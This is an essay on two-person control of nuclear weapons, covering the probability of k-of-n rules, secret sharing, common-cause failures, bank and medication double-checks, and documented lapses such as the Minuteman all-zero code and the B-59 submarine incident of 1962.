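For a 2-of-2 rule, the wrongful rate is *p*² and the blocked rate is 1 − (1 − *q*)². For a 2-of-3 rule, they are 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ and 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.05. Nobody has published real values, and *p* would differ from one threat to another.

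| Rule | Wrongful launch | Genuine launch blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 1 in a million | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 3 in a million | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 in a billion | 14.3% |
| 2-of-5 | 10 in a million | 0.003% |

Moving from one key to 2-of-2 cuts wrongful launches a thousandfold but nearly doubles the chance of blocking a genuine launch. Adding a third key-holder while still requiring only two (2-of-3) makes wrongful launches three times as likely as under 2-of-2, but cuts the blocked rate by a factor of 13. A 2-of-3 rule is therefore better than a single key on both measures, although it removes the veto that each person has under 2-of-2. The 2-of-5 row corresponds to the normal voting rule in a Minuteman squadron.

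### Enforcing the rule with mathematics

Ordinary padlocks can enforce a k-of-n rule, but the number of locks grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open and no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

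Splitting a code into pieces is easier but leaks information. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history published by Sandia, cites a 1973 report on how technicians recoded early PALs. Two men each set half the code. On a five-digit combination lock, each set two digits and both saw the middle one, so each man knew three digits and had only 100 combinations left to try.

Shamir's method removes this leak. For a 2-of-3 rule, the dealer who distributes the shares hides the secret as the starting height of a straight line and gives each key-holder a different point further along it. Any two key-holders can work out the line, and therefore the secret, from their points, but one key-holder alone cannot.

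Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer does the arithmetic on a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 12 counts as 1. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and works out 7 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The answers are 12, 17 and 22, which are 1, 6 and 0 on the clock. Each key-holder receives one of these three clock numbers.

Key-holders 1 and 2 can compare shares and see that the line rises from 1 to 6, so its slope is 5. Stepping back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. Key-holder 2 alone knows only that the line passes through 6 at *x* = 2. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits that point, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

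For a larger *k*, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine (a polynomial of degree *k* − 1). A longer secret needs a bigger clock with a prime number of hours, such as 1,000,003 for a six-digit PAL code. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, uses this method to protect a recovery key for part of that system. Pedersen reports that at least five shareholders must combine their smartcards to restore the key.

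Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, extended the idea in the late 1980s to groups whose members are not interchangeable. In one scheme, two senior officials can do what would take three junior ones. In another, an action needs a quorum from each of several parties, such as two delegations to a treaty, so one side cannot act alone however many of its members agree. He also studied shares that people hold in advance but cannot use, even if they all conspire, until someone sends a further piece of information.

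That last design addresses a problem much like that of giving crews what they need to launch while withholding the ability to do so. No public evidence establishes that American launch or unlock codes use secret sharing, though one might suspect it because of where Simmons worked.

The method also has limits that matter for weapons. Whoever or whatever combines the shares then holds the whole secret. Any *k* − 1 shares are provably useless, but a share surrendered at gunpoint works as well as one given freely.

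### When one cause moves every key-holder

The one-in-a-million figure for 2-of-2 depends on the two people going wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of each person's wrongful consents are common-cause failures, meaning they come from something that affects both people, such as a convincing forged order or an error in the manual they both learned from.

The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million. The other 90 per cent of wrongful consents are independent and coincide with probability 0.0009², or 0.8 in a million. The total is about 101 in a million, so the 2-of-2 rule fails about a hundred times as often as it would if all wrongful consents were independent.

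A third compulsory key would barely help, because it would almost eliminate the coincidences but the shared cause would still produce 100 wrongful launches in a million occasions. If β is the shared fraction, no number of keys can reduce the rate below β × *p*. With β at 10 per cent, extra keys can make a launch system at most ten times safer than a single key. Even a β of 0.1 per cent would double the 2-of-2 rate compared with having no shared cause.

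Key-holders can also become unavailable together, for instance when one explosion kills two crews. If 10 per cent of absences have a shared cause, the 2-of-3 rule blocks 1.1 per cent of genuine launches, up from 0.7 per cent. The share blocked by the 2-of-2 rule hardly changes, since a single absence is already enough to block a launch.

The value of a second key therefore depends mostly on β. No published source gives β for launch crews, so evidence about it has to come from other kinds of work.

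### Two keys in the bank

Pedersen found two-person control in the protection of money about a century before the Cold War, where people often place its origin. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. According to Pedersen's account, the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, on the coast, so that nobody could open a safe on the train. A thief named Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from a contact inside the company. He found the other in an unlocked cupboard, copied it, and emptied the safes on the way.

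Banks turned the practice into a rule largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association worried about customers who claimed that something had vanished from a safe deposit box. It recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, and that the company never keep a key to a rented box. It also complained that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, which let one person satisfy a 2-of-2 rule. By 1914 one company could tell the US Supreme Court that the customer and the company had to act together to open a box.

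Pedersen found no American military document on two-person control of weapons from before Kennedy's 1962 order on PALs. He suggests that other industries copied the banks, but has no records from 1914 to 1962 to show how.

Threats can defeat a two-key system even when both key-holders are honest. In November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each had keys and knew part of the vault's combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened them until they opened the vault, then left with three tons of gold.

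An insider had given the gang a door key, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards, which let the gang coerce both of the people it needed. He was a third employee with no part of the combination, so this was not collusion between key-holders.

In December 2004 a gang seized the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan, and held members of their families. Both men had keys to the vault. They worked a normal day on the gang's instructions, waited for their colleagues to leave and let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million. Police later arrested Ward on suspicion of conspiracy, but he was found not guilty.

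In both robberies the second key-holder gave way for the same reason as the first. Against a gang that has identified every key-holder it needs, β is close to 1, and the second key mainly adds another person to threaten. An honest employee with a family may be easier to coerce than a dishonest employee without one. Early rules for choosing bank staff required honesty and prudence, but Pedersen notes that they did not mention susceptibility to coercion.

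A launch crew on alert is much harder to reach than a bank clerk. The crew also does not have the unlock code until an order arrives, so kidnapping all its members would not be enough to launch a missile.

### When extra people make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. He described three ways:

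- Common-mode error: an addition brings a new way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard, for example, may turn out to be the thief's accomplice.
- Social shirking: each person takes less care because others are also watching.
- Overcompensation: an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks.

If two key-holders are independent, shirking would cancel the benefit of the second key only if it made each of them about 32 times more likely to consent wrongly than one careful person acting alone. If 10 per cent of their wrongful consents share a cause, a ninefold increase is enough. Shirking is therefore most dangerous where the key-holders already depend on the same information.

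In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic security system. Common-mode error and shirking could each make security worse, but overcompensation alone did not. A simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent, but not how often they occur. Sagan conceded something similar in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford. He recalled that a published exchange about his article had been fairly theoretical, and that he and his critic had realised from it how little good empirical work existed on insiders.

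Airlines faced a practical version of the dispute. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. He used an override, meant to keep hijackers out, that disabled the captain's emergency code for up to five minutes. Canadian and American regulators responded within days by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, and the European regulator recommended the same.

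Many European pilots objected. When one pilot left, the second person would be another crew member, who might not know how to fly the aircraft and might have passed weaker background checks. In a survey by the European regulator, in which 86 per cent of respondents were pilots, a significant number thought the rule created more risk than it removed. By the end of 2016 the regulator had proposed letting airlines decide for themselves.

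Pilots have an obvious interest in resisting supervision, but the nuclear two-person rule supports their objection, because it also requires a second person who understands the task. A cabin attendant could have opened the door for the captain, which alone might have saved the Germanwings flight, but would not have recognised subtler sabotage.

### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals provide better data, because nurses double-check medicines thousands of times and researchers can count the mistakes. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose separately. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, which makes the second more likely to agree even if the first is wrong.

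In 2016 researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but the nurses did one for only 36. For 92.5 per cent they did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, and for the rest they did an incomplete check or none. A reviewer who counted even small departures from prescriptions and procedures as errors found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

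When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses' choices may explain some of the difference. We can learn little about independent checks from the data on mandatory ones, because almost none of the mandatory checks were independent.

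In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked through simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. If the members of a pair fail independently, the chance that both miss an error is the square of the chance that a nurse checking alone will miss it, which gives a prediction to compare with the pairs' results.

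| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Predicted for an independent pair | Caught by actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

Overall, pairs missed about twice as many errors as expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to the expected rate. For less experienced nurses, adding a second checker reduced missed errors only slightly, and the drop could be chance. These nurses also caught fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than they did alone, which suggests that they relied on the second nurse to catch what they missed. Some of the shortfall may instead be because both nurses tend to miss errors that are hard to spot.

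Other studies point to a benefit that is real but small or unreliable. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulated emergency. Seven of 21 pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without, but the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

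*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, judged the evidence insufficient. Only three studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a defence of the practice, replied that errors fell in all seven studies that had tested for an effect, though it acknowledged that some had weak methods. It also mentioned cases in which a junior nurse caught a mistake but a senior nurse talked them out of acting on it.

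A second person can also check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

The hospital percentages do not carry over directly to launch crews, because comparing codes with a sealed card leaves less room for misjudgement than calculating a child's dose. But crews also see far more drills than real orders, which gives them plenty of time to develop a habit of agreeing with a colleague.

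### What makes key-holders independent

Key-holders need separate information. Two missile officers who compare the same message with the same kind of card can catch each other's mistakes, but a good enough forgery would deceive both. Technicians on the older American submarines were in an even weaker position because they never saw the message.

Bellovin, whose PAL research appears earlier, helped design a safeguard for computer administration that deals with this problem. According to Pedersen, two administrators must each make a change from scratch on separate copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the copies match. In a test, the designers asked users to plant a hidden way into the system. Each user did it differently, so the safeguard caught every attempt. Two administrators who agreed on their method beforehand could still defeat it.

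Incentives and the chain of command matter as much. A junior officer whose career depends on the senior one has a reason to go along with him, like the nurse who dropped her suspicion. Casinos often have a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission watch the same money being counted, because the two answer to different employers. France applies the same principle to nuclear orders through its separate security chain.

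The last requirement is that key-holders be able to refuse, which the guards at Brink's-Mat effectively could not do. One way to meet it is to keep a key-holder out of reach. A security consultant quoted by Pedersen advises credit unions to have one employee enter the building in the morning while another watches from outside. A robber hiding inside can threaten the first employee, but she cannot open the vault without her colleague, who calls the police if she fails to come out and give the all-clear.

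Refusal makes a system less reliable on the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Suppose that each of two key-holders, when available, would refuse one genuine order in ten because he disagreed with it. The 2-of-2 rule would then block about 27 per cent of genuine launches, up from 9.75 per cent. The American system avoids most of this increase by selecting crews who will carry out any authentic order, so its key-holders check one another's misconduct but hardly check the president's judgement at all.

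## How were the locks and two-person rules bypassed or left unused?

Nobody is known to have launched or detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority. The controls have still failed many times in smaller ways, often because the organisation in charge left a lock open or because people who were supposed to check each other skipped the check together. It was rare for anyone to defeat a lock. Most of the known cases come from the US Air Force. Other nuclear states may have done no better, but few of them let legislators, reporters and former officers investigate.

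### The code of eight zeros

Bruce Blair, later a prominent researcher on nuclear command, was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. His launch centre had a panel of eight thumbwheels for dialling the code that unlocked its missiles. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the code to eight zeros. The launch checklist told crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. In his view, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than that the lock might obstruct a real order.

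Blair had just asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about these locks. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential to central control. When he heard about the zeros, he said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". If he remembered correctly, he had relied for years on a safeguard that his own forces had made useless.

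The story spread widely only in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee then asked the Air Force whether it was true. The Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Fun Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), a trivia site's account of the dispute, reports that the Air Force also said a launch takes two separate processes and codes that the launch centres do not store.

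Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents:

| Document | What it records |
|---|---|
| Minuteman manual, revised June 1973 | The thumbwheels normally stand at eight zeros. The crew enables the missiles by turning a switch, and the checklist has no step for entering a code. |
| Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 | A programme to take the enable code out of the launch centres and fit a panel that works only with an unlock code sent in the launch order. |
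| Minuteman manual, revised March 1978 | A new step, in which the crew dials in the unlock code before turning the switch. |

The two manuals cover different models, Minuteman II and Minuteman III, so comparing them does not prove that the procedure changed. The command's history is better evidence because it describes the change directly.

The Air Force's denial and Blair's account could both be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the equipment that sent the enable command. The working code may therefore have been stored inside the panel, and the zeros may have been only the thumbwheels' resting position. If so, eight zeros never enabled a missile, but the crew still needed nothing from outside. Only this last point matters for safety, and the command's history supports Blair on it, describing the launch centres of the time as having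 an "independent launch capability" that the new panel was meant to remove.

Parts of the popular story have less support. The manual and Blair's service cover only the early 1970s, although press reports dated the all-zero code from 1962 to 1977. Crews of the first Minuteman model enabled their missiles by flipping switches rather than entering a code. Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order, but that order covered weapons in Europe, and in 1963 the Department of Defense put off its decision on a Minuteman lock.

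Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, corrected Blair on another point. The panel was part of a use-control system for the missile, not a PAL, which sits inside the weapon's own tamper-resistant barrier. The all-zero code therefore made a launch easier for a disloyal crew but did not help a thief who had removed a warhead. Bellovin was not surprised by the code, because the Pentagon greatly feared that a malfunction would stop it from using its weapons.

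Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who reviewed Blair's material, thought Blair was right about the larger history, in which Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards because it feared they would make the weapons harder to use. Neither side was neutral, since Blair campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons and the Air Force had a reputation to protect. But Blair published documents that anyone can check, and the Air Force's reply, as reported, does not mention the 1977 change.

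The paired keys, the second crew's vote and the inhibit command remained in place throughout, but all of them depended on people. Only the missing control would have stopped a launch if enough crew members had acted together.

### The warning of 1977

Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, made that argument in print without mentioning the zeros. They wrote that four crew members in two launch centres could launch missiles without approval from anyone above them. They thought these officers well deserved the public's trust, but that the system left too little margin of safety if that trust proved misplaced.

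Blair and Brewer were just as worried about outsiders getting into the launch centres. The Air Force let thousands of people without security clearance visit working launch centres every year for public relations. Visitors had to give a name and a social security number, which the Air Force did not usually verify. Once they were inside, the two officers on duty were responsible for them. Blair and Brewer compared the officers to airline crews, who could do little about hijackers until airports began screening passengers.

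Their first recommendation was a coded lock whose code would arrive with the president's order. They acknowledged the familiar risk that a well-aimed Soviet strike on the few people who could release the code might prevent the whole force from launching. They therefore wanted the authority to release the code held as high in the chain of command as possible without endangering the chain itself. They also proposed airport-style screening and an end to visits, which would save money but might look like needless secrecy.

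The Air Force assured Blair and Brewer several times that it had taken "appropriate actions", but would not say what these were because the information was sensitive. They warned readers not to assume that the weaknesses still existed, but objected that outsiders could not judge an assurance without details.

According to the article, published in September 1977, a new enabling system was already on the way, so the dates do not support crediting the article with getting the lock switched on. Blair's 2004 column nonetheless puts the article and the activation side by side, and Bellovin describes the official reaction as apparently swift. Blair's earlier pressure may have helped, since he had been writing to the Air Force since leaving it in 1974, and members of Congress had taken up the matter for him.

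The documented reason for the new panel was Rivet Save, a programme that saved money by cutting the number of crews and letting one officer sleep on duty. To make up for having only one officer awake, planners moved the unlock code out of the launch centres, which incidentally gave the Air Force its best protection against a disloyal crew.

### Asleep on alert

Blair says that crews slept on duty long before the rules allowed it, and that the Air Force tolerated it. The old schedule makes this easy to believe. Craig Manson, a former crew member quoted in the National Park Service's *Missileers*, described 40-hour tours divided into eight-hour blocks. He spent 24 of those hours underground, where he was not supposed to sleep. The last block was a night shift, and he might then have a three-hour drive home. In July 1977, the Air Force replaced these tours with a single 24-hour shift.

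The officers also had little to keep them awake. On quiet days they worked towards degrees, played cards or read magazines, which some crews called their "frontline defense against alert boredom".

The rules now let one officer sleep, and the Department of Defense maintains that at least one is always awake. In a letter published by Arms Control Wonk as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), Blair claimed that the officer on watch quite often dozed off too. He had left the force before the rule changed, so he was presumably relying on what others told him. Nobody has published a count, and crews are unlikely to report that both officers fell asleep.

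In one case that became public, three members of a launch crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area on 12 July 2008 while responsible for classified launch code devices, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Several people were supposed to keep the devices under continuous control, and all of them failed at once. None of the three was at a launch console, and the Air Force said the codes stayed secure.

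The Air Force disclosed the incident 12 days later. It barred the three from missile duty, reprimanded them in writing and docked their pay for two months. It also sanctioned six more officers, including two squadron commanders, so it evidently did not think the three tired officers were the only problem.

That same month the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, received a tip about what seems to have been a separate case, in which an airman at Minot had taken a launch code device home. In its *Letter to General C. Robert Kehler, U.S. Strategic Command* (2008), POGO accused the Air Force of misleading the press and the public about its investigation. The tip is an allegation from an unnamed source, and the Air Force denied that a breach had occurred.

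In 2013 the Air Force punished officers at Minot and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for leaving the blast door of a launch centre open while a colleague slept. The public learned of it from press reports that October. An intruder who got past the guards above ground would have had only one waking officer to overcome, but would still have lacked an unlock code and a second crew's vote. In the launch centres of 1973, the same lapse would have exposed a console that needed no code from outside.

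### Tests that everyone had to pass perfectly

The Air Force uses inspections and exams to check whether crews know their job. In March 2013 inspectors gave Minot's missile wing a passing grade in crew operations, roughly a "D". The wing then took 17 launch officers off duty for at least two months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Comfort* (2013), news reports revealed this in May and angered some members of Congress, and General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, had to answer questions about it at a House hearing.

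In early 2014, investigators looking into drug use in the Air Force discovered that launch officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. They identified 34 officers at first, and 92 eventually lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*.

Former officers blamed the way their superiors used the tests, in which a merely good score counted against an officer's career. In TIME interviews summarised by Mladenka and Wilson (2014) in a Ploughshares Fund news digest, one former officer recalled a commander saying that an officer could nobly take the tests without help but would never be promoted.

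It was unreasonable to expect perfect scores every month. Suppose that each monthly test has 30 questions and that an officer has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of a perfect score is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, on one test and 0.99^360, or under 3 per cent, on every test for a year. If most of a commander's officers get perfect scores all year, either they are extraordinarily accurate or they are helping one another.

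The cheating damaged the evidence that each officer could notice the other's mistakes, as the two-person rule requires, though it did not open any lock or weaken any vote. Many of the cheats may have known their work well, and they also had to perform in simulators, where copying is harder. But their test results could no longer show which officers were competent.

Deborah Lee James, the new secretary of the Air Force, visited all three missile bases. She concluded that the testing was too onerous and suggested incentive pay, medals and other recognition for missile crews, the Arms Control Association reported. The Pentagon also asked a few experienced former officials to assess the resulting action plan within 90 days.

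Several former missile officers doubted that this would be enough, because the job had become a career dead end. Robert Goldich, a former defence analyst at the Congressional Research Service, said that if crews did not believe their work was important, "no combination of programmatic incentives can really fix things". Convincing them is harder than fixing a bad test, because since the end of the Cold War the Air Force has asked young officers to spend long shifts preparing for an order that almost nobody expects to come.

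### Six warheads that nobody missed

Two-person rules also apply to moving and storing weapons, and the worst known failure of the period happened during a move. In August 2007 the Air Force was flying old cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. The missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear ones. Airmen took the missiles out of storage, towed them to a B-52 bomber and loaded them. An officer in the aircrew inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the nuclear warheads were missing from storage or gave them the protection they require.

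Several groups in turn had a duty to check the missiles. The checks were meant to be independent safeguards, but each group acted as if an earlier one had already done the work. This looks like the social shirking that Scott Sagan warned about.

The incident did not test the controls on using the weapons, because the aircrew did not know what it was carrying, had received no launch order and had no unlock code. The danger was that weapons nobody was treating as nuclear could be lost, stolen or involved in an accident.

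Ground staff at Barksdale discovered the mistake when they came to unload the aircraft. The press learned of it within days, and in February 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee held a public hearing, published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). That June, after the discovery that the military had also shipped missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed both the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general. In 2009 the Air Force created Global Strike Command to put its bombers and land-based missiles under one headquarters with no other job.

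### Fifty missiles out of contact

Global Strike Command had its own incident in October 2010, when the launch centres of one squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for most of an hour. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, the head of the command, told reporters that he had set up an Operations Review Board to investigate, according to Defense Daily. The Air Force attributed the failure to an equipment fault, not an attack.

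This is an example of common-cause failure. If each of the squadron's five launch centres were out of action 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all five would be out together about once in 3.2 million occasions. A single fault in the network connecting them removed the protection of having five centres.

Such a break works against both halves of the always/never dilemma, because a crew that cannot reach a silo can neither launch its missile nor inhibit an improper launch. Officials said that the president had not lost control of the force, since an aircraft could have sent the launch commands. That covers the "always" half, but an aircraft standing by to launch does not replace a crew that watches for misuse and can stop a launch. The unlock code still protected the missiles, because no order had gone out and nobody in the field had the code.

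### Why two people cut the same corner

No single cause explains all of these cases. Pressure for readiness explains the all-zero codes but not the flight to Barksdale, and the communications break in Wyoming began with an equipment failure. In the human failures, the people who were supposed to check one another all stood to gain from the same shortcut.

The two-person rule works against a rogue officer because his partner almost certainly does not want to start a war. It works much less well against fatigue or boredom. Both officers are tired at the same hour of the night, will be passed over for promotion if they fail the test, and answer to a commander who wants good results. β, the share of failures with a common cause in the earlier calculation, is probably small for malice and large for laziness. Adding a third person from the same unit would not help much, since all three members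 of a crew at Minot fell asleep.

Superiors often shared the incentive, because a squadron looks better when its members score perfectly and report no trouble. In the letter that Arms Control Wonk published, Blair described an officer in the late 1980s who accidentally fired his pistol on duty at the Wyoming base. His colleagues, up to the squadron commander, tried to cover it up. This is one man's account, but it resembles the accounts of cheating in the TIME interviews.

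In every case several layers of control remained, and the failures never combined to give anyone a usable weapon, so the controls as a whole were not a sham. But the cases that became public are not a fair sample, and it is hard to tell how common such lapses are. Blair cites a list, released under freedom-of-information law, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, or roughly 300 a year. The list includes both broken handling equipment and deliberate violations of safety rules. A high count can also be a sign of honest reporting, and a unit that reports no incidents might deserve more suspicion.

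People who had no part in the shortcuts, and so had nothing to lose by exposing them, brought the failures to light. Ground staff at another base found the warheads, investigators in a drug inquiry uncovered the cheating, and a former officer made the all-zero codes public almost thirty years after he had served with them. The partners and commanders closest to a shortcut usually knew about it first, but they had the most reason to keep quiet.

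## Has a second person ever stopped a nuclear launch?

A second person probably stopped a nuclear launch once, aboard a Soviet submarine in October 1962, but he seems to have done it by persuading his captain, and nobody has established that he held a formal veto. Another claim, about American missile crews on Okinawa the same weekend, depends on one man's memory, and several of his former colleagues reject it. No crew is known to have refused a genuine launch order, but no government has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

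### Two jobs for a second key-holder

A second key-holder can check that an order is genuine with the message and a sealed card. To judge whether anyone should obey it, he needs to know what has happened in the world and what the weapons will hit, and an American missile crew learns little of either from its orders.

The Air Force trains and selects its missile crews to carry out valid launch orders and discourages them from refusing. Published descriptions of their simulator sessions mention no practice in refusing a valid order, and the screening programme tries to remove people who might hesitate. The Air Force also removed a trainee, Harold Hering, who asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

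A crew that performs every check correctly will therefore carry out an order sent by mistake with the right codes. Submariners have had slightly more latitude. American captains were supposed to consider whether a launch message made sense in the circumstances, and Robert Forsyth and his colleague on a British submarine privately added their own condition.

### B-59 under the Sargasso Sea

In late October 1962 the US Navy was hunting four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear, with a yield of about 15 kilotons, close to the Hiroshima bomb's. The Americans, who did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the submarine captains later told interviewers that the explanation never reached them (National Security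 Archive, 2012).

By 27 October the submarine B-59 had almost no battery power left. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of its radio-intercept team, gives the best-known description of what followed. Orlov remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C, men fainting one after another, and explosions that felt like sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. After an especially strong blast, he shouted that war might already have started and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Orlov quoted him as saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all."

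Savitsky then controlled his temper and decided to surface after consulting two officers: Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be travelling on B-59.

In October 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, gave reporters a "sound bite": "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The quotation appears in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Orlov gave Arkhipov less credit, saying that the captain controlled his own anger and consulted Arkhipov and one other man before surfacing.

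In another version, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines, gave this account to the researcher Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 (National Security Archive, 2022). American aircraft flew low over B-59, firing their guns and shining searchlights. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking, called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. According to Ketov, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

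Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, a navigator, also left recollections. Peace News summarises them from *Nuclear Folly*, by the historian Serhii Plokhy. Both men agreed with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was submerged. Leonenko also described a second order, given on the surface, with the destroyer Cony as the target. The Cony's captain had a signalman flash an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov saw the message and shouted down to stop the preparations.

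### How good is the testimony?

The accounts disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. In Ketov's account, he was stuck at the top of the stairway. In the version based on Leonenko's memories, Savitsky had already reached the control room, the signals officer got stuck coming down behind him, and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors only after the two ships had exchanged signals.

None of these four men witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, and his only known public statement about it is a conference talk, Arkhipov (1997), *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells. He said the searchlights dazzled the captain, Savitsky, so badly that he "physically could not give any orders", and that when Savitsky could see again, it was clear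 that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear order or any action of his own.

The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation of the story, because Arkhipov said that the captain could have dived by instinct and thought the firing meant war. This is a generous reading, since Arkhipov presented the dive only as something that could have happened. But he had a reason to leave things out. He began the talk by calling a 1995 newspaper article about the submarines' nuclear weapons part of a plot to defame Soviet commanders.

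A draft report that the submarine commanders prepared in December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59 either. The Archive infers that they meant to keep the incident secret, but they would also have left it out if it had never happened. In 2002, the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). Ketov was one of those captains, so he seems to have changed his mind by 2012.

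Three men aboard remembered an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, so Savitsky probably gave one. The evidence that Arkhipov stopped him is weaker because it comes from people who were not beside him, some of whom spoke after the story had become famous.

### Did three officers have to agree?

In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of both Maslennikov and Arkhipov. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that two officers would normally have been enough and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was on board. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order.

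No first-hand account from B-59 describes such a vote. Orlov wrote only that Savitsky consulted the other two. The standing instruction that Arkhipov quoted let a captain use conventional weapons on an order from the head of the navy or if someone attacked the submarine, but it did not cover nuclear weapons.

Other evidence points to different rules. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. That would be a form of predelegation that left the decision to one man. On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer responsible for the torpedo's security told his captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters.

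These rules are hard to reconcile. A captain whose submarine is sinking cannot wait for headquarters, and a three-person vote would be pointless if headquarters had to approve anyway. Perhaps the instructions were confused, or different officers had heard different versions of them. Russia has not declassified its documents on the submarine operation, so the rule remains unknown.

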